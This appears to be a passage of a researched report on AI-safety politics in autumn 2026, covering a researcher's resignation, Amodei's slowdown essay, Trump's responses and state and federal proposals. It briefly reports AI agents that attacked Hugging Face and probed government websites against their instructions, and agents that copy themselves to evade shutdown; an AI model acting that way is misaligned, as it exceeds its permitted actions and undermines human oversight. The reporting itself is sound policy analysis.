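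Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision by themselves. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

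Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with warnings before, but none had reached an audience like this. MPR News ran an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the next afternoon. A day later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported an audience of 100 million people for his posts. By the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the first post, X's counter showed 172 million views, 167,000 reposts and 801,000 likes. One person can account for several views, so the audience was smaller than the view count, but it was still far larger than AI safety usually gets.

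Evan Hubinger's reply probably alarmed people as much as the resignation did. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post, he wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He personally put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

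Hubinger's ten-year period ends in about 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about six years earlier, and Coxon gave no probability, so it is wrong to say that Anthropic's safety researchers expected a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

Hubinger is hard to dismiss as a salesman, because he knew the state of the research as well as anyone and was admitting something awkward about his own employer. But his figure was a judgment, since there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Mok complained that such estimates attach an arbitrary-looking percentage to an equally arbitrary period, and mainly confirm what people already believe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He called it a mistake to imagine AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because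 the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

Hubinger's second admission, that Anthropic had no plan yet, was in some ways more useful to politicians, because a candidate did not need an opinion on the probability of extinction to ask why a company was building something it did not know how to control. By the end of the week, members of Congress were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session and act on AI.

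### Amodei's essay

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had rejected earlier calls for a slowdown, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published accounts of this. If nobody checked the process, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

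His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that it had done little harm, but he feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of much more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder cases had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, rather than treat it as OpenAI's problem.

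The July incident is not enough to support this second argument, because METR's investigators documented only what the agents did with the abilities they had. Whether more capable agents would behave equally badly depends on how fast abilities grow and whether training methods improve in the meantime. Amodei was worried about both when he gave his figure of six to twelve months, and he said explicitly that this was his own opinion.

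Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023, when activists and researchers first called for one. Models at that time could barely deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later models. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of that work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

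Amodei used "pacing" to mean a slowdown, not a pause. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. This was much less than Bernie Sanders had been demanding. Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization such as METR the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
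2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies would need their governments' support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and to find ways of verifying them.

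Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models for such dangers before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest, and he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other.

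China also limited how far the second step could go. Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He hoped to gain a year or two, which democracies acting alone can do only if their lead is at least that long. He therefore asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad.

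The third step is difficult because it needs China's cooperation. On the Monday after the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's help in pacing AI while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. The tension they described is real, though Amodei might answer that the Cold War treaties he admired were also made by rivals who went on competing.

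### What the other companies promised

The replies came the same day. At about eleven, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This was a surprise because Musk had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown. In further posts he recalled his years of warnings and repeated that he thought human-level AI was a greater risk than nuclear weapons, but he did not offer to change anything at his company.

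Sam Altman of OpenAI went further at 12:30. He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said his company had been discussing it for weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his post, in which he called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same." He gave no date or details. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already postponed the launch of a model called Astra that week to strengthen its safeguards, and that Altman had told employees the company was considering slower development.

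In an interview released on the Saturday, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Waiting meant putting off raising a very large sum of money, which is some evidence that he was sincere, though OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic and might have had other reasons to wait.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded for Google at seven in the evening. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct," he wrote. He mentioned DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body but did not promise to admit embedded evaluators.

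Berkowitz concluded that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development. Their leaders did say they favored this, but the companies had agreed to much less. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let inspectors in, Google had approved of a direction, and Musk had written three words. None had committed to a pace, for instance by promising not to train a model above a certain ability before a certain date. An evaluator at Anthropic could check whether the company was keeping its promises, but none of those promises concerned speed.

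### Doubts about the slowdown

Berkowitz himself pointed out the next morning that the companies still had to agree on what oversight and "slow" meant, and then follow through. He also suggested a less flattering motive, that volunteering for restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, made the same point more sharply late on Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, for instance to keep out smaller competitors. The accusation that the alarm was an election stunt soon spread through conservative media.

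Sacks's dare was a reasonable test of the first step, which any company could take by itself, but a less fair test of the rest. Amodei had argued that a company slowing down alone would mostly give up its position to a rival, and that companies cannot safely agree on limits without the government's help. Altman welcomed federal standards, but he partly undercut this argument by saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety.

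Critics who wanted stricter regulation were not satisfied either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and was willing to assume he meant it. But Anthropic was winning that competition. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the basis of a market it valued at $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a note to his newsletter's readers, Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried about all this, but not enough to delay the sale.

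Karpf's best objection was to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors, Karpf replied, because the government can severely penalize a bank that ignores them, and METR has no such power. METR's work at OpenAI in August partly supports both men. With six days of access, METR was able to correct the company's explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it could not have made OpenAI act on what it found. Amodei wanted governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would partly answer the objection, but in September no law required them.

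Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, hoped the moment would change how the AI industry measures success. He told the Associated Press that people judge airlines by whether they arrive on time and how long they have gone without a crash, but tolerate failures in AI that they would never accept in commercial flying. Airlines operate under a regulator that can ground them. The AI companies needed the federal government for anything comparable, and for the second and third steps of Amodei's plan. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called the fears behind it a hoax.

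## President Trump's response, from "hoax" to a task force

Trump's first answers to Amodei were milder than the word "hoax" suggests. On Sunday, 13 September, a reporter at the Irish Open, held at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but complained that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen." He did not say who these forces were or which guardrails he meant. He talked about AI again aboard Air Force One on the way home.

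Trump had accepted the idea of some rules, at least in passing, the day before he attacked it. When he said much the same thing in November, reporters treated it as news.

### Six posts on 14 September

On Monday Trump posted about AI six times on Truth Social, his social network, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). It was the third day in a row that he had rejected calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

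Trump wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and called himself the "Hoax Buster." He described it as "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam," and suggested that the people now asking for guardrails had also warned about the climate. He said the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He claimed there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He asked when anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He accused Amodei in particular of pretending to be a "perfect little angel."

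In the same posts Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant the export controls that took two of its models off the market in June, or the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a security risk. The boast did not necessarily contradict his talk of a hoax, which referred to an AI takeover, with robots "marching into our Cities." He could reject that and still think a model that was good at hacking was dangerous, which was the premise of his own executive order in June. But he did not draw the distinction himself, and his line about a smart president was hard to reconcile with it.

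Trump took a greater political risk by mentioning data centers in the same sentence as AI. People can object to a noisy data center next door without believing anything about superintelligence, and many of Trump's own supporters had turned out to oppose such projects. Trump called the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers."

### The case for pressing ahead

There was an argument underneath the capital letters, and parts of it are hard to answer.

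The first part concerns growth. Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He was exaggerating, but investment in data centers and computer equipment had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, which led wealthier Americans to spend more (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Stocks slipped on the Monday of the posts at the prospect of a slower build-out. A president who expects voters to judge him on the economy has good reason to worry about a deliberate slowdown.

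Trump's example of the harm regulation does was weaker. He wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced €13 billion for four data center sites there, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

The argument about China is the best of the three. If advanced AI brings military and economic power, a country that slows down while its rival does not gives up that power and its say over how safely the technology develops. Amodei accepted much of this and had limited his proposed slowdown to what the American lead allowed. But Trump treated winning as a form of safety in itself, while Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to make the models safe. Altman had answered Trump's version of the argument over the weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should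 justify recklessness."

Trump offered little evidence for his claims about China. He claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" a hands-off policy on AI, but did not say where Xi had done so. The day before, China's minister of state security had published a warning that AI endangered the country's security. On the Monday when Trump said China was happy about the campaign against AI, China's commerce ministry denounced Amodei's plan.

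The question about the executives' motives amounts to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks had made over the weekend. Company heads have a duty to their shareholders, so if they ask for rules, they probably expect those rules to hurt somebody else more. The suspicion is fair, and people who want much stricter regulation share it.

However, Trump said the regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." If he was right, the executives' request for it would be evidence that they were sincere. He also did not address Amodei's explanation that no company could safely slow down alone.

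Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, explains the strength of Trump's views differently. In this account, AI gave Trump a race that America was winning, huge buildings to point to, a rising market and technology executives competing for his attention. The warnings came from a familiar opponent, experts telling him no. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the boom as his own and the alarm as an attempt to take it from him. That would explain the comparison with his impeachments, which otherwise have nothing to do with AI. However, this is an interpretation of Trump's psychology and does not affect whether the argument about China is correct.

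### Vance, Johnson and the rest of the party

Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, Stan reports. Johnson's support had the more immediate practical effect because he controls what the House votes on, and members had spent the previous week asking him to keep it in session to deal with AI. Vance's support made him look less likely to outflank the Democrats by endorsing a data center moratorium, as the pollster Adam Carlson had feared in August.

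Trump also had help from Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia. Trump called him that Monday while Huang was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over," and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had a financial interest in easing that alarm, because Nvidia sells the chips that data centers run on.

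The Republicans who disagreed with Trump were running for office that fall. Superville and Tang observed that he had continued to support data centers while candidates of both parties distanced themselves from them. Two of his party's most prominent nominees, Stacy Garrity in Pennsylvania and Mike Rogers in Michigan, had already called for a temporary halt to data center construction. The reasoning in Monday's posts would place them both on the side of the conspiracy. Rogers later broke with the president over AI itself.

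### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the posts, Trump invited the people he had been mocking to the White House. On Tuesday, 29 September, he and Johnson met the heads of the big technology companies, and Trump announced that they had all signed a voluntary accord. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang and Elon Musk.

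Under the accord, each company would put in place "robust internal controls," work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text also included the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump signed the accord fifteen days after writing that a smart president was all the control AI needed.

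Trump was careful to describe the accord as something less than regulation. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police." He called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026) and "almost like a constitution, in a way" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*), though unlike a constitution it was not enforceable in court. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other," but the steps in the accord had each company checking itself, with an auditor's help.

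The accord was broader than what Amodei had asked for on 12 September, but it allowed less scrutiny. Google, Meta and Musk's company now promised to let an outsider check their controls, which none of them had done in the first round of replies. But an auditor who tests whether a company's own controls work has a much smaller job than an evaluator with a badge and a laptop who can look into how the models are trained. The accord's main steps did nothing about the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed, but he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

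Trump said that day that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday, 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Trump had been trying to rebrand AI, and "super intelligence" was his new term for it. The name did not limit the group to superintelligence as researchers use the word.

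According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force was to coordinate the government's work on keeping the country ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) linked the task force to the previous week's meeting. It was presumably the oversight Trump had promised there, although the mission he announced was much wider than monitoring one agreement.

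This was a mandate to coordinate and consult. It gave the group no power of its own to test a model, delay a release or fine a company. Some of its members did have powers in their regular jobs, and these may matter more than the task force's title:

- Andrew Ferguson chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. Antitrust law was one of the obstacles to a joint slowdown, so the companies would want to know his view of any agreement between them. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Ferguson as heading the group alongside Clayton.
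- Emil Michael was the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which had been fighting with Anthropic since February.
- Scott Kupor ran the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. The White House order in June had already told his office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Trump's decision to put an intelligence chief in charge suggests that he saw AI primarily as a national security issue. Clayton was also new to the most sensitive aspects of AI, as his Senate confirmation hearing had taken place only in July.

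### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's next notable statement came after the election, in an interview that CBS broadcast on *60 Minutes* on 8 November. Asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he added, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he also sounded willing to work with Democrats on the subject, but that it was unclear how far this openness went.

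Trump was wrong about China, which has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. The mistake matters because he made his acceptance of American guardrails depend on the comparison with China.

Eleven days later, in Shenzhen, China, he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," which needed careful management. News organizations differ on a key word in his next remark. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation." Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust."

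If Trump opposes robust regulation, he has taken back most of what he said on *60 Minutes*, but if he opposes globalist regulation, he has only refused to let an international body make the rules and could still sign an American law.

Trump seems somewhat more likely to have said "globalist." *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also reports that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts, and the word suits both him and his audience. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) has "robust" but took it from the White House press pool, whose notes reporters share, so a single mishearing could have spread. In both versions, he went on to reject "anything to control and stifle" AI, which is broad enough to cover many domestic laws.

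### What changed in policy

Very little of this changed what AI companies had to do. At the start of September the government had its voluntary framework for testing models, and by late November it also had a voluntary accord and a task force to coordinate its work. IANS pointed out that in his Shenzhen speech Trump announced no executive action or bill and named no rule he meant to withdraw.

Trump's tone changed much more than his policy. In September he called the danger a hoax, and by November he was telling foreign leaders that AI had bad elements that someone had to manage. The change was still smaller than it looked in the headlines. He had called the idea of machines taking over the world a hoax, and he did not take that back when he said he could live with guardrails. The accord's line about future laws falls between tone and policy. It committed nobody to anything, but it gave supporters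 of a federal law a sentence the president had signed.

The only binding measure of these weeks was a Commerce Department rule issued days before the Shenzhen speech. It extended license requirements for advanced AI chips to data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. Amodei had asked for this kind of crackdown in his essay, but the September warnings probably did not prompt the rule. Business Standard connects it to the fallout from an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia and Huang, who had left the company by then.

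### Whether the election caused the shift

The approaching vote may have pushed Trump toward the accord and the task force. He signed the accord five weeks before election day, when AI had become a political liability. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about the technology, and the Speaker of the House, whose majority was at stake, attended.

But Trump had other reasons to act then. The heads of the companies he was counting on for growth had just publicly asked for oversight. There was alarm abroad too, and the UN Security Council was preparing to discuss AI. His administration had also started to change its approach before any of this. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, dates the change to June, when the executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later signaled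 a "more cautious, custodial stance." On that view, the "hoax" posts were a temporary departure from a policy that was already becoming more cautious.

The other explanation is that losing the election changed Trump's mind. He made the guardrails remark in what CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) calls a post-midterm interview. The interview also covered the Republican losses, and he spoke of working with Democrats, who were about to take over Congress. Any president in that position has a reason to sound flexible. But he had already said "We can put guardrails" in Doonbeg seven weeks before the vote. His remark to CBS was also an answer to a question, so its date partly reflects when CBS asked. And within two weeks he was promising foreign leaders that he would not let anyone stifle AI.

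The campaign probably helps explain why Trump wanted a public agreement with the companies in September. By the time he spoke in Shenzhen, the defeat on 3 November had led to little more than a friendlier answer on television.

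## What leading Democrats proposed in September

Many news reports in September 2026 described "potential candidates" with ideas about AI, usually meaning people who might run for president in 2028. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, used the phrase that way on 18 September. Many of the Democrats in the news that month were not running for anything in November. Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg held no office, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was in his last months in office, and Senators Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego of Arizona had at least two years left in their terms. Those who were running included Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was defending his seat in a state Trump had won in 2024.

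Most voters therefore could not vote for or against the Democrats who proposed these plans. They could decide who would run Congress, and nearly every proposal needed a federal law or the president's cooperation, neither of which Trump was offering. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 September he promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and blamed Democrats for the public's worries.

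Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, at least 22 elected politicians had responded with calls for legislation. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reproduces a list of them compiled by a user of X: two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives, all but three of them Democrats. Some asked only for "action." Others proposed specific measures, which differed greatly in what they would do and who could put them into effect.

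### A pause, a slowdown and a treaty

The most drastic proposal was a pause. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, both called for one. Bernie Sanders had done so in August.

A compulsory pause would need a law forbidding companies to train models above some level of ability. Nobody can measure a model's ability before it exists, so the law would probably have to limit something officials can measure in advance, such as the computing power used for training. Congress would have to pass the law, and if Trump vetoed it, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. The law would apply only to companies within reach of American law, so the objection about China is strongest against a compulsory pause.

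Harris made a milder proposal, writing on X just after the weekend of Dario Amodei's essay, "We must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development." She also called for safety standards and urged Trump to seek a treaty with countries such as China. Lyman (2026), in *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, quotes her three aims for the treaty, which were to end dangerous uses, limit how fast AI advances, and set testing standards shared by all countries.

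Days earlier, Amodei had ranked the same three aims by difficulty, with the speed limit as the hardest. Harris proposed one treaty covering all three. If her negotiators insisted on all of them, disagreement over the speed limit could delay a ban on AI-designed biological weapons that both governments might be willing to sign.

Companies could agree on a slowdown among themselves without waiting for a treaty, but Amodei had predicted that this would raise antitrust problems. By 19 September, four paying users of AI chatbots had filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against any joint commitment. Congress could remove that reason with a narrow antitrust exemption.

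OpenAI then slowed down on its own, pausing the training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. This weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. However, a short pause is much easier for a company than a long one, and OpenAI had special reasons to pause, since its agents had just been caught probing government websites.

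A treaty depends on the president more than any of the other proposals do. Only the president can negotiate one, and two thirds of the senators voting must then approve it. With 47 Democrats in the Senate that fall, approval would have required the votes of about 20 Republicans. A president can also make an agreement with another government without the Senate, though a successor can drop it just as easily.

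Ossoff used this dependence on the president as a campaign argument. At a rally on the weekend of Amodei's essay, he said "a capable president" would send inspectors into frontier labs, prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward a treaty. The list was as much a criticism of Trump's inaction as a program, and a senator could enact only part of it. Inspections would also support a treaty, since the United States could hardly offer China a verified limit on AI development if it had no way of checking its own companies.

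The US would have a chance to raise the subject with China the following week, when Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet in Washington and AI governance was likely to come up, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Each country saw the other as the problem, according to the report's full title.

Harris continued to call for AI safeguards after September. On 14 October, she told an audience in Seoul that "the window is shutting" on safeguards and that AI developers had to be included in the discussions, according to Shim's *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). By then she was also proposing a federal body to oversee AI, according to KFBK News Radio's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026).

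### A licensing agency and a ban on self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, had proposed such a body the day after Coxon resigned. He wanted a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, and criminal penalties for anyone who released a model without certification. He also wanted hearings with researchers such as Coxon, and protection for engineers at AI companies who report dangers. He later told Politico that the country needed to "ban self-improving AI."

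Khanna's plan would reverse the policy of Trump's June order, which disclaimed mandatory licensing. A company would submit each finished model to a new agency and could release it only after the agency certified it. Congress would have to create and fund the agency and define certification.

Defining a safe model would be difficult. Aviation regulators can certify an airliner because engineers broadly agree on what makes one safe to fly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had just admitted that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. An agency could still test for narrower dangers, such as a model helping people make weapons or breaking out of its test environment. A certificate based on those tests would be useful, but it would not prove that the model was safe.

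Certification before release also would not have covered the incident that alarmed people most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test inside OpenAI, and no customer was using them. Amodei and Coxon thought the greatest danger lay in companies' own experiments, which a rule about releases does not apply to.

Khanna's ban on self-improving AI would apply there, but its effect would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. Newsom's office later described recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could comply with a ban on only that by keeping a few people involved, while a ban on all use of AI to build better AI would prohibit much of what frontier companies were already doing. Legislators would have to choose a rule between the two, perhaps a limit on how much of its AI research a company may automate.

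Buttigieg took a position close to Khanna's on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September. He said that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity, and compared the regulation he wanted to that of nuclear energy and aviation. He called for rules, limits and "a kill switch on rogue AI," under a framework that officials could change every 30 days. Such frequent updates would address a real problem, since AI changes faster than statutes do. But federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider comments on it, which takes months or years, so Congress would have to give the officials unusual freedom. People who already worry about the government licensing software would probably worry more if it could rewrite the license conditions every month.

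Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut was less specific. He accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine" and said the problem could "easily be solved" by a regulatory system that let research continue safely.

### Inspectors, a workers' fund and a Senate committee

In a speech on AI on 17 September, Shapiro called for federal rules requiring independent third-party oversight and more transparency, and for putting safety "above all else." This was close to the first step of Amodei's plan, except that Amodei had volunteered his own company, while Shapiro wanted the law to bind all AI companies. A federal requirement would give evaluators the legal backing that METR lacked at OpenAI, if it penalized companies that ignored what the evaluators found.

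Shapiro also pointed to an executive order he had signed in Pennsylvania, which he said set "real guardrails." The order governs how the state government uses generative AI, not how companies such as OpenAI train their models. Shapiro acknowledged this limit and said that AI would require national and international leadership.

Kelly told Politico that he would introduce a bill the following week to create a fund, paid for by AI companies, to support workers whose jobs the technology disrupts. Congress would have to decide how much each company owed and who could claim. Deciding who could claim would be harder, because an employer that lays people off in a bad year may not know, or want to say, how much of the decision was due to AI. The fund would address the public's most widespread worry about AI but do nothing about the dangers Coxon described, and a politician can support it without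 taking a position on extinction.

Gallego called AI "a true existential threat" but made the most modest proposal. He wanted the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a select committee devoted to AI as soon as possible. The Senate can vote to create one without the approval of the House or the president. Such a committee can hold hearings and, if the Senate gives it the power, force witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. It cannot regulate anyone, but compulsory testimony would reduce Congress's heavy reliance on what AI companies choose to disclose.

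### California's order of 18 September

Newsom could act without waiting for Congress. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which his office advertised as advancing "an AI kill switch." The order's text is more cautious, and most of it concerns inspectors.

The order speeds up two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Senate Bill 813 sets up certification for "independent verification organizations," outside bodies with the technical skill to assess AI models for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) summarizes both laws.

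The order sets three deadlines for the state's Government Operations Agency:

- **16 November 2026:** recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts.
- **1 May 2027:** publish the criteria and procedures for organizations that want certification as independent verifiers.
- **1 December 2027:** complete the preparations for the auditor registry and begin to run it.

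"Independent oversight" in the order starts with the state deciding who is qualified to inspect. Even on the faster schedule, verifiers would not know the criteria until the spring of 2027. The order lists making frontier companies let verifiers work on their premises among the changes for the experts to consider, so existing laws did not already require this. The other changes were the kill switch, independent checks of the safety documents that companies must already file, and a wider definition of the incidents they must report, which would cover a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face.

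In the order, Newsom only asks the agency whether requiring a kill switch would be technically feasible and effective, though Colvin describes the order as speeding up a law that calls for kill switches. Five days later, Newsom named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Two of them, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, had worked on AI policy in or for the federal government. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies how legal systems could govern AI, and Jason Goldman is a former Google and Twitter executive.

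Newsom had also rejected the idea once before. His order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including its kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The experts' report, published on 18 November, defined "kill switch" more precisely. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, the state could order an immediate shutdown (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*).

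Anthropic had already shown in June, when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that a company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers. The switch would not work on a model whose files people have downloaded, or on agents that have copied themselves to computers elsewhere. A state would most want the power over agents that avoid being shut down.

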